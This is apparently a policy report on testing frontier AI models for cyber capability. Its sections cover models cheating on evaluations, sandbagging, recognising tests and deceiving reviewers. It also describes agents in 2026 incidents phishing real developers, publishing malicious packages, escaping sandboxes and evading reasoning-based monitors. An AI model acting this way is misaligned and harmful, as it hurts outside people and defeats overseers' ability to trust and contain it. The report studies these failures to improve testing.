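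The formula makes "many years" look even less plausible. To last three years, a test that took five months to build would have to be 420 times as hard as one that challenges current models if progress follows the slower rate, or 16,000 times as hard if it follows the faster one. Multiplying the 14-hour horizon by 16,000 gives a task that would take more than a century of full-time work. The trend isn't reliable that far ahead, but progress would have to slow enormously for IFP's assumption to hold at the frontier.

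IFP's assumption holds better in other cases. Testing software, laboratory methods and marking schemes can all last for years. Some abilities also improve more slowly than others. On Irregular's small evasion challenges, for example, GPT-6 Astra did hardly any better than Sol. And a test that is too easy for the best models can still measure weaker ones. In July, The Last Ones still clearly separated Kimi K3 from the leading American models. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months in cyber, so tests stay useful for them that much longer. The American centre does a lot of this testing, so IFP's assumption is less damaging for the centre's assessments of Chinese models than for its pre-release tests.

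At the frontier, though, testers have to keep building new tests. If a range takes five months to build and lasts six, one team has to spend five months out of every six building replacements. If it lasts only two months, the programme needs two or three teams for that one kind of test, and other domains need their own teams. A centre that followed IFP's plan and moved its builders to other work would be left with tests that were too easy for the next models.

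### Building faster

Each month saved in building a test adds a month to its useful life, and testers can save time by buying part of a range ready-made. SpecterOps, which helped AISI with its ranges, advertises dozens of ready-to-use scenarios in *Cyber Ranges for AI*, along with custom ones. But a developer could buy the same scenarios and train on them, so a government would need to keep some parts exclusive, and those would take longer to build.

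AI models can also do some of the work of building tests. For its tests of unsanctioned attacks, AISI used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole environment, including the responses to each command. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that no action in these tests touched a real system. New simulated scenarios should take far less time to build than a working network, since nobody has to set up machines.

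Simulation suits tests of behaviour, which look at what a model tries to do. It is much less suitable for measuring ability, because the simulator may show an attack working when it would fail on a real server, or the reverse. Testers could instead have a model write the code for a real range and then check it themselves, though checking a network for accidental weaknesses is slow. The model may also build only the kinds of obstacle it knows about, so its range may be a poor test of abilities that a stronger model has and it lacks.

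### Ranges with adjustable difficulty

A range could have adjustable difficulty settings. As models improve, testers could remove the attacker's initial foothold, shorten the time allowed, add machines or introduce defenders. AISI's plan for two starting points in Zero Energy is a modest version of this. If testers ran each model at several settings, they would see where it began to fail rather than only whether it passed.

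Active defence looks like the most promising setting, because Zero Energy lacked it and flat scores on Irregular's evasion challenges suggest that models still find it difficult to stay hidden. In April, AISI said it would work on ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Human defenders make a range more realistic, but they are expensive, they get tired, and different teams respond differently. AI defenders are cheaper and can work on every run. But if testers upgrade the defender along with the attacker, the score shows which side is ahead but not how much the attacker has improved. Keeping the defender fixed avoids that problem until attackers become too capable for it to challenge them.

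Adjustable settings also cover only the kinds of difficulty the designers thought of. Adding more machines may make an attack longer without making it harder. Each combination of settings needs its own checks, since an error like the one in Zero Energy could affect only some of them.

### Real and unsolved tasks

Testers can also use new problems that keep appearing in the real world, for example by updating an old test with them. According to noze, OpenAI used a version of ExploitBench rebuilt from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on it, compared with 100% on the original. The rebuilt test can therefore still measure improvement. But the gap between the scores has at least two possible explanations. The model may have seen the older flaws in its training data, or the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. Unless testers know which explanation is right,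 they can't compare scores on one version with scores on the next.

Testers can also ask models to attack current software with no known flaws, as Irregular does with FrontierCyber. These tasks can stay hard for a long time, and a success is unusually convincing. A failure is hard to interpret because the software may have no exploitable flaw. Once a model finds a flaw, the testers should report it so that the software's maker can fix it, which means they can't reuse the same task for the next model. The findings are dangerous until the fix is released, so testers need strict rules about who can see them.

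### Private reserves

Keeping a stock of unpublished tasks addresses only the problem of models learning the answers in training. A programme could hold back some finished tasks, use a few on each major model and retire those afterwards.

Holding tasks in reserve doesn't keep a test hard when models really improve. Zero Energy was new when the Astra models solved it, so they can't have memorised a solution. Stored tasks also go out of date as fast as tasks in use. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a task stored for that long needs to have been twice as hard at the start. A large reserve is therefore wasteful at the frontier, and it makes more sense for testers to keep a small one and replace it often. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the tasks for mistakes.

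### Measuring speed and cost

When models succeed on every run, testers can still compare the time and cost of each run. On Zero Energy, the two Astra models succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and 11 of 11, so their success rates don't show which is better. At 95% confidence, those results are compatible with true success rates as low as 78% and 76%, respectively. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 36% as long as GPT-6 Astra's and cost 39% as much, a clear improvement over a model about ten weeks older.

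Defenders can use these figures directly. An attack that takes 15 hours leaves a security team less time to react than one that takes 43. The cost of an attack limits how many targets an attacker with a fixed budget could try.

Cost and running time can both change for reasons unrelated to skill. Part of the saving on Zero Energy comes from a price cut, since GPT-6.2 Astra's output tokens cost a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra's. Running time depends partly on how fast the developer's servers respond. Token counts avoid both problems, although not all developers' models divide text into tokens the same way. With any of these measures, testers learn how efficiently a model does something it can already do, but not whether it could defeat a stronger network.

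### Keeping old and new results comparable

Nearly every remedy for a test that has become too easy makes later results hard to compare with earlier ones. Such comparisons are useful. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out, AISI could judge how big an advance Mythos Preview was partly by comparing it with earlier systems on cyber tests AISI had used since 2023. If AISI had replaced all its tests every six months, its scores would have had no common scale.

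Testers can keep some continuity between an old test and its replacement by running both on the same few models. If three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on the old test and 5%, 15% and 35% on the new one, testers can at least loosely relate later scores on the new test to earlier scores on the old one. This works only if some models score between the extremes on both tests. Testers therefore have to introduce the replacement while the old test still separates the best models. If the replacement takes five months to build, they have to start work when the best models still fail most of the old test.

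## Can results be trusted when models cheat or recognise a test?

Even a test that is hard enough for the newest models can give misleading results. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Refusals, broken tools, small token budgets and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) make it look less capable. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can make it look better behaved. The worse errors before a release are those that make a model look safer than it is, because they could let a dangerous model through.

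### How often models cheat

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat in some cyber tests. AISI counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the task's scope or breaks the rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. In these tests, models are supposed to hack the intended target and nothing else. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked the machine they were running on, or probed the test software for the answer.

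AISI used another language model to read the reasoning and actions in each run and label any cheating. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples they had found by hand. It flagged 14.1% of runs by GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% by GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% by GPT-5.5, 9.1% by Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% by Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher.

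Testers could not rely on the models to report their own cheating. When asked, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. They know of no successful cheating in the published scores, but they can't rule out that they missed some.

In 2025, CAISI, the American centre, searched its old transcripts for successful cheats, which it defined as solutions that exploited a gap between what a test was meant to measure and how it worked in practice. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule.

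| Test | How models cheated | Runs with a successful cheat (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known flaws) | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

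The last figure comes from only 15 tasks, and several of them had loopholes that more than one model found. Exploiting one loophole in a test that small can add almost 7 points to a score. Even GPT-4o, released in 2024, exploited one, so exploiting them doesn't require a frontier model. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked on Cybench guessed an answer at least once, and none of the guesses was right.

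It isn't clear whether stronger models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, but CAISI cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic in which more capable models generally had higher cheating rates. That study used impossible versions of benchmark tasks, which a model could pass only by cheating. AISI's tasks were mostly solvable, and its comparison covered only a few models, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

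peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a wider gap between models on a benchmark that tempts them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, mostly in just two of the test environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next least likely to cheat, did so in about 30%. AISI thinks that a developer's training methods, and not just a model's ability, strongly affect how often the model cheats. A low rate could also partly reflect a model's skill at spotting traps.

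Cheating also takes up testers' time. AISI reports that it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI has responded by running its coding tests offline, restricting cyber tests to approved websites and rewriting unclear rules, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Restricting internet access has a downside, because real attackers have it and a model may need it for legitimate work. When testers catch a successful cheat, the fairest response is probably to close the loophole and run the task again. If they only mark the attempt as a failure, they won't know whether the model could have solved the task honestly.

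### Refusals and sandbagging

AISI learned how badly refusals can distort a score when it analysed 6,390 transcripts of its own cyber tests. Nine models, released between February 2024 and May 2025, had attempted each of 71 tasks ten times. Staff first read failed attempts at ten of the tasks and noted anything that looked like a fault. They then recorded the length of every transcript, the types of message in it and the tools the model had used. After that, they searched for telltale phrases and had another model label the messages in a subset of transcripts.

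One model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Other models tried for a while and then gave up, claiming the task was impossible or asking the user for help. One wrote a long farewell that began "My dearest friend". Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high". A pass rate would have shown all of these behaviours only as failures.

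How much refusals distort a result depends on whether they are random or concentrated on certain tasks. If a model that would succeed on 10% of attempts refuses 30% of them at random, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts drops from 65% to 52%. If it refuses every attempt at certain tasks, it scores zero on them even if it could do them.

Sandbagging is harder to spot because a model that fails on purpose can look the same as one that lacks the ability. UK AISI tested ten detection methods in 2025 in an "auditing game", in which one team tries to uncover what another has hidden in a model. Researchers also train "password-locked" models to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. In one study of these models, two kinds of further training failed to bring out their full ability, according to the research roundup *AI Safety at the Frontier*. The roundup notes that natural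 sandbagging could be harder to detect than the artificial kind, or easier if the model writes down its plan.

When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to underperform, monitors missed it. The experiment shows that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted. Developers take that possibility seriously. The safety report for Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

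### What evaluation awareness changes

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings (凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026).

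That figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was in a test, or that it would have acted differently if it hadn't suspected one. Suspicion makes a result unreliable only if it changes what the model does. An employee who wonders whether a strange email is a phishing drill may still handle it exactly like a real attack.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often treating a situation as a test changes a model's behaviour by inspecting internal activity, the signals a model computes between reading its input and writing its output. An investigator with tools for interpreting these signals reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that treating the situation as a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43%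 of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection is fair, because the 43% could include both harmless changes and concealed misconduct.

A more direct method is to change how real a test looks and keep everything else the same. In one comparison, peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint not to cheat, so awareness of being tested may not explain the whole drop.

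A tester could apply this method to any behaviour test:

1. Write several versions of the same scenario, such as one that is openly a test, a neutral one, and one with realistic files and tool responses.
2. Run each version the same number of times, with the same tools and token budget.
3. Compare how often the model misbehaves in each.

By the usual formula, testers need about 200 runs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 10% rate and a 20% rate. They need about 2,300 to detect the difference between 1% and 2%, which is a problem for tests of rare behaviour.

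Making tests realistic is the hardest part. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away. In April 2026, AISI put the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

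### Reading transcripts at scale

If AISI's 6,390 transcripts averaged 10,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours to read them all, or more than two years of full-time work. Reading a small sample could easily miss rare cheating. If a cheat appears in 0.3% of runs, as on Cybench, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has a 74% chance of seeing none. The reviewer would need to read about 1,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

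Testers therefore use language models to review transcripts. In the system described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), staff list known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what does and doesn't count. Three reviewer models each get the list, the transcript, the score and the intended solution, then report any cheating and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The system keeps detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and staff check the apparent successes themselves. Showing the reviewers the intended solution reduced false alarms considerably, because a hacking challenge can hide its answer in many ways.

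Other testers can now use Inspect Scout, which AISI developed with Meridian Labs, instead of building such a system from nothing. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) shows how to build a scanner with Scout that grades refusals on four levels, from none to persistent. It also recommends making the scanner cite passages so people can check its claims. Its example starts with only ten transcripts.

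Scanners can label a problem without showing how a long run unfolded. *Transect* (2026), another AISI tool, builds on Scout and turns a transcript into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the original messages. It can also sort helper agents by role. The tool should be useful on a cyber range, where a run may last many hours.

These tools can only search the transcripts someone gives them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which models had reached real systems. The search missed a set of relevant transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then ran a lightweight filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This review found nothing else as serious.

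The reviewer model can also be wrong or dishonest. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on AI to analyse the transcripts and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Using reviewer models from different developers would reduce this risk, though models with similar training may miss the same problems.

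### Which checks fit into 30 days

The simplest way to check the testers themselves is to have a second team repeat the test. This works best if the second team gets the same model version but sets up its own prompts and tools, because a shared set-up would repeat the same faults. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published transcripts that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while they had not. But repeating a test won't solve the problem of evaluation awareness if the model recognises both tests.

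The hours in the table are rough estimates for one subject area, such as cyber, assuming the basic tools already exist. The transcript figure assumes that a scanner flags 12% of 6,390 runs, each flagged run takes ten minutes to check, and adapting the scanner takes a week.

| Check | Access needed | Staff hours | Feasible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan transcripts and read flagged runs | Full transcripts, preferably with reasoning | 170 | Yes |
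| Compare more and less realistic versions | Interface, preferably with reasoning | 80 | Yes, with scenarios written beforehand |
| Train the model further to reveal hidden ability | Fine-tuning, directly or through an interface | 120 | Only if the developer agrees beforehand |
| Inspect internal activity | Weights, or the developer's own tools | 240 | Rarely, for a team new to the model |
| Repeat tests with a second team | Same model version and safeguards | As many as the original tests | Yes, if both teams start together |

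A 33-person American centre could assign roughly three people to each model, which gives them about 500 working hours in 30 days. Scanning transcripts and comparing versions in one area would take half of those hours, leaving the other half for all the other tests. Some testers get less than 30 days, and in July several told Axios that they were getting far less time than before. A small centre could realistically do the first two checks in the table but would have to rely on developers or outside groups for most of the rest.

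### Do behaviour tests still count?

On a pessimistic view, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model almost always suspects that it is being tested. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, and that this happens in 96% of runs. Of 500 runs without misbehaviour, only 20 would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Those 20 runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate of up to 14%, whereas 500 such runs would have put the limit at 0.6%.

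XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests modelled on AISI's July incident, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Comparing the same models on more and less realistic versions of the tests would be a good way to settle the disagreement.

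Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated people, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers conclude that testers should treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly decides nothing is real could do the same damage outside a test. The exact rate of bad behaviour is less informative, because some models may behave worse when they believe nobody can get hurt.

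Capability tests are more reliable. Recognising a test doesn't give a model the skill to break into a network, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy are evidence of that skill whether or not it believed it was being tested. A failure is evidence that a model lacks the skill only if the model tried. Testers can encourage effort with a helpful-only version, good tools and further training on correct solutions, but none of these guarantees that the model will try.

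Checks for sandbagging are therefore most useful where a result is reassuring. There is little point in looking for hidden cyber ability in a model that already solves every range. Checking Astra's scores on OpenAI's four biology prediction tasks would be more useful, because all four were reassuring.

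## Can testers safely contain the models they test?

To find out what a skilled attacker could do with a model, testers have to give it hacking tools, plenty of time and a target, and switch off its safeguards. Until the summer of 2026, some testers also connected it to the open internet, because real attackers have internet access. These conditions make the results more accurate, but they also mean that a gap in the test environment can let the model attack computers belonging to people outside the test.

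### AISI's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an older one. Seven models made 122 attempts. According to AISI's incident report, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these attempts, targeting real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to trick the maintainers of a public software project into accepting malicious code.

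Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). At a rate of 21%, ten more Mythos 5 runs in the same set-up would have had about a 90% chance of producing at least one more case. This assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent, because agents in separate runs found each other through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

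AISI noticed the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, three days after it started. Its general security monitoring had flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself, so an agent that used only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

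No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines meant to separate it from AISI's other systems. But AISI had left internet access open so that agents could download tools. It had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going out of scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

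AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. According to a diagram from the technical report described by Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to that environment. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office did not immediately say whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act.

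AISI's staff reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages. They also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Anthropic did its own analysis, and AISI agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Independence matters here because AISI designed the test and Anthropic trained the model, so each has an interest in how much of the blame it gets.

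### Would clearer rules have prevented it?

AISI published the exact prompt. After reading it, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. If loopholes were the whole explanation, a better prompt would solve the problem.

AISI's October investigation suggests it wouldn't. Järviniemi and colleagues summarized the record of the worst run up to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

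After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Testers would normally put such a rule in the main prompt, where it might work better. But even a 3% failure rate is too high for a test that runs hundreds of times.

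The investigation also found that when models attacked, they mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. A monitor that searched the models' reasoning for such mentions would have missed at least 43% of each model's attacks. Anthropic's new monitors for reviewing completed transcripts would likewise have missed what Mythos 5 did during an incident in the company's own tests, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated (Anthropic, 2026). Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

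AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. By 1 October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had made the three changes it promised in August: it tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reassessed how it designs its tests and their environments. Cyber tests used to have internet access by default, but staff now have to justify it.

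AISI described this as the first phase and resumed most of its evaluations. It is still expanding its work on security, sandboxing and monitoring. It also wants more realistic simulations, because GPT-6 Astra recognised the simulated version of the July incident too often for the researchers to trust the results.

### The developers' own incidents

Developers had similar failures in 2026, and some of them did more damage.

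| Incident | Setting | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internal cyber test with refusals reduced and few outside connections | Agents exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages | Tests that tempt models to attack systems outside the task; wider monitoring |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Outside cyber test with reduced safeguards | Models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website | Joint guidance on containment, in preparation |
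| Anthropic, four incidents | Cyber tests built by one outside partner; prompts said there was no internet | A set-up error left the internet open | Live monitoring, stronger environments, security requirements for partners |
| AISI | Cyber test with deliberate internet access | No limits on where agents could go, and no live monitoring | Restricted access, live monitoring, checks on test design |

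In the worst of Anthropic's cases, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, and the model used leaked credentials to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. Anthropic did not discover a January incident until August, so AISI's three days compare well.

Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is probably right, but OpenAI's case shows that partial isolation can fail against a strong model. OpenAI's technical report records two earlier signs of trouble in the same package software, Artifactory. Agents used it to send each other messages in May and compromised it in early July, causing an outage. They then found a separate flaw and escaped through it.

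The Irregular incident was partly a failure of communication. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites a source who said the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run. A government tester that borrows a range from a contractor and a model from a developer could easily have the same problem. Before the first run, all three should agree in writing on who checks the network and who can stop the test.

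### What a safe test environment needs

The most important protection is a network that blocks every connection unless staff have approved it. Most agents need the internet only to fetch tools and documentation, which testers can copy into the environment beforehand. Copying them takes staff time, and an agent that needs something they didn't copy must do without it, so its score may underestimate what an attacker could do. A package server that fetches new tools on request is more convenient, but OpenAI's agents got out through one. Read-only web access isn't fully safe either, since an agent can put stolen data into the address of a page it requests.

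Some abilities, such as finding information about a target's staff, depend on the live internet. Testers can measure these using invented people on a simulated web. The simulation is less realistic, and a model that detects it may behave differently. That matters mainly for behaviour tests, so the loss of realism seems worth accepting for most capability tests.

Live monitoring should focus on what the agent does, such as which machines it contacts, because its reasoning can mislead a monitor. False alarms are the main drawback. AISI's July runs averaged about 1,740 messages. If a monitor wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, about 82% of runs of that length would have at least one false alarm. Pausing a run for each alarm would slow the test, and ending the run would ruin the results. Testers can limit automatic blocking to clear violations, such as contact with an unapproved address,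 and send doubtful cases to staff.

Someone also has to be on duty to deal with those cases while the agents run. Anthropic's incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours, longer than a working day. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five full-time staff once leave is included, or 15% of the 33 people the American centre could afford on a $15 million budget. A smaller team could pause its agents overnight, but then a 34-hour run would take most of a working week.

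The person on duty needs a way to stop everything at once. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures in advance. Drills take time away from evaluations, and a real shutdown may destroy days of results unless the software saves its progress. Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already sent, so the shutdown plan should include contacts at the companies most likely to be affected.

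Agents should also be able to stop a task. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An exit button would be easy to add, but a model may use it to give up on hard tasks. That would lower its score, so testers would need to record these exits separately from failures.

Credentials are another weak point. The Australian guidance recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke. Each run should have its own credentials, which should not give access to anything outside the test. Separate credentials would also have protected AISI's statistics, because attempts are not independent when agents share accounts and advice. These measures take more work to set up, and a long run can break if its credentials expire partway through.

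Testers also have to prevent unauthorised access to the model and their test records. Criminals could use a version without safeguards or transcripts that contain working attacks. In April 2026, unauthorised users got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through a third-party contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Named accounts, access logs and a short list of users reduce the risk, but a short list also leaves fewer people to help when several models arrive at once.

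The same applies to results. During the July investigation, AISI and Anthropic let a small number of researchers read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted ones, which seems a sensible compromise. The American government has reportedly gone further and told its testing centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre still published assessments of two Chinese models in July, so the order, if it stood, did not stop all such reports. A blanket ban keeps dangerous details secret, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding mistakes.

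Only tests that use secrets, such as details of weapons or government networks, need classified facilities. These facilities are the most expensive of these protections, partly because everyone who works there needs a clearance. A closed model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the developer would also have to install a copy on approved government machines. With a 30-day window, the developer and the government need to have arranged this before the model exists.

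### Should testers pause until the protections are in place?

AISI was right to pause its riskiest tests. Mythos 5 had acted outside the permitted limits in about a fifth of its runs, and the people it targeted had never agreed to take part. As a public body, AISI would have had little defence if it had knowingly repeated the test and somebody had been hurt.

But pauses have serious drawbacks when developers keep releasing models. AISI's pause lasted about 65 days. If the five developers that work with the American centre released 25 models a year, four or five would come out in that time. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both came out during AISI's pause. The developers also kept using and testing their models, so the pause removed an outside check but not the danger.

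This pause probably disrupted testing less than its length suggests. AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release, so it could not have tested the model in time even without the pause. The White House's request to keep new models from AISI also covered roughly the last week of the pause. Meanwhile, AISI kept working on Astra in simulations, where no action could reach a real system, and published worrying results on 28 September, before most of its testing resumed.

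This suggests that testers should suspend only tests that combine reduced safeguards, hacking tools and an open connection, rather than stop all testing. Those tests can resume once they have network limits, live monitoring and a stop procedure that works. Question sets, simulations and fully offline ranges can continue. Clearances and classified rooms can wait unless the test uses secrets.

Testers could shorten the next pause by keeping a second, simpler environment with no outside connection ready in case the main one fails. The backup would sit idle for much of the year and produce somewhat lower scores, but a lower bound on a new model's abilities before release would be more useful than a realistic score two months later.

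Testers may soon have less choice about these protections. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet security conditions before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If the same conditions applied to government testers, one that didn't meet them could lose access to the version it most needs, even if its managers would accept the risk.

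## Do test results change what gets released?

Running a test safely is only worthwhile if the result can affect what happens to the model. In 2026 results sometimes changed a release. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its own test results. The US government also restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but its testing centre seems to have had little part in imposing those restrictions and a somewhat larger part in ending them.

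| Model | Who tested it | Main finding | Who decided | Did the finding matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Anthropic, AISI | Could take over a simulated company network | Anthropic | It alarmed officials, but a key US agency still lacked access weeks later |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Anthropic, AISI, US government, private testers; Amazon after release | No universal jailbreak; Amazon found a narrow one | Commerce Department, amid White House lobbying | Amazon's finding did; the tests before release apparently didn't |
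| GPT-5.6 (June–July) | OpenAI, AISI, CAISI | CAISI's findings are unpublished | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Possibly, in ending the limits |
| GPT-6 Astra (August–September) | OpenAI, AISI, Irregular and others | Critical cyber ability | OpenAI | Yes |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and decided for itself who could use it. AISI's tests that month gave the British government good evidence of the model's cyber ability. In Washington, by contrast, the White House hastily set up a task force of several agencies, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting, according to IFP. CISA, the agency that helps defend critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model weeks after its release.

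CISA needed the model itself to find out which flaws an attacker could discover with it in the systems the agency protects. More tests elsewhere would not have met that need. The early access in the June executive order is partly an answer to it.

### Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic released these two versions of one model on 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

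Three days after the release, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the concern that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models and use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

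A report from Amazon, not a government test, prompted the ban. Amazon's researchers had found prompts that got Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

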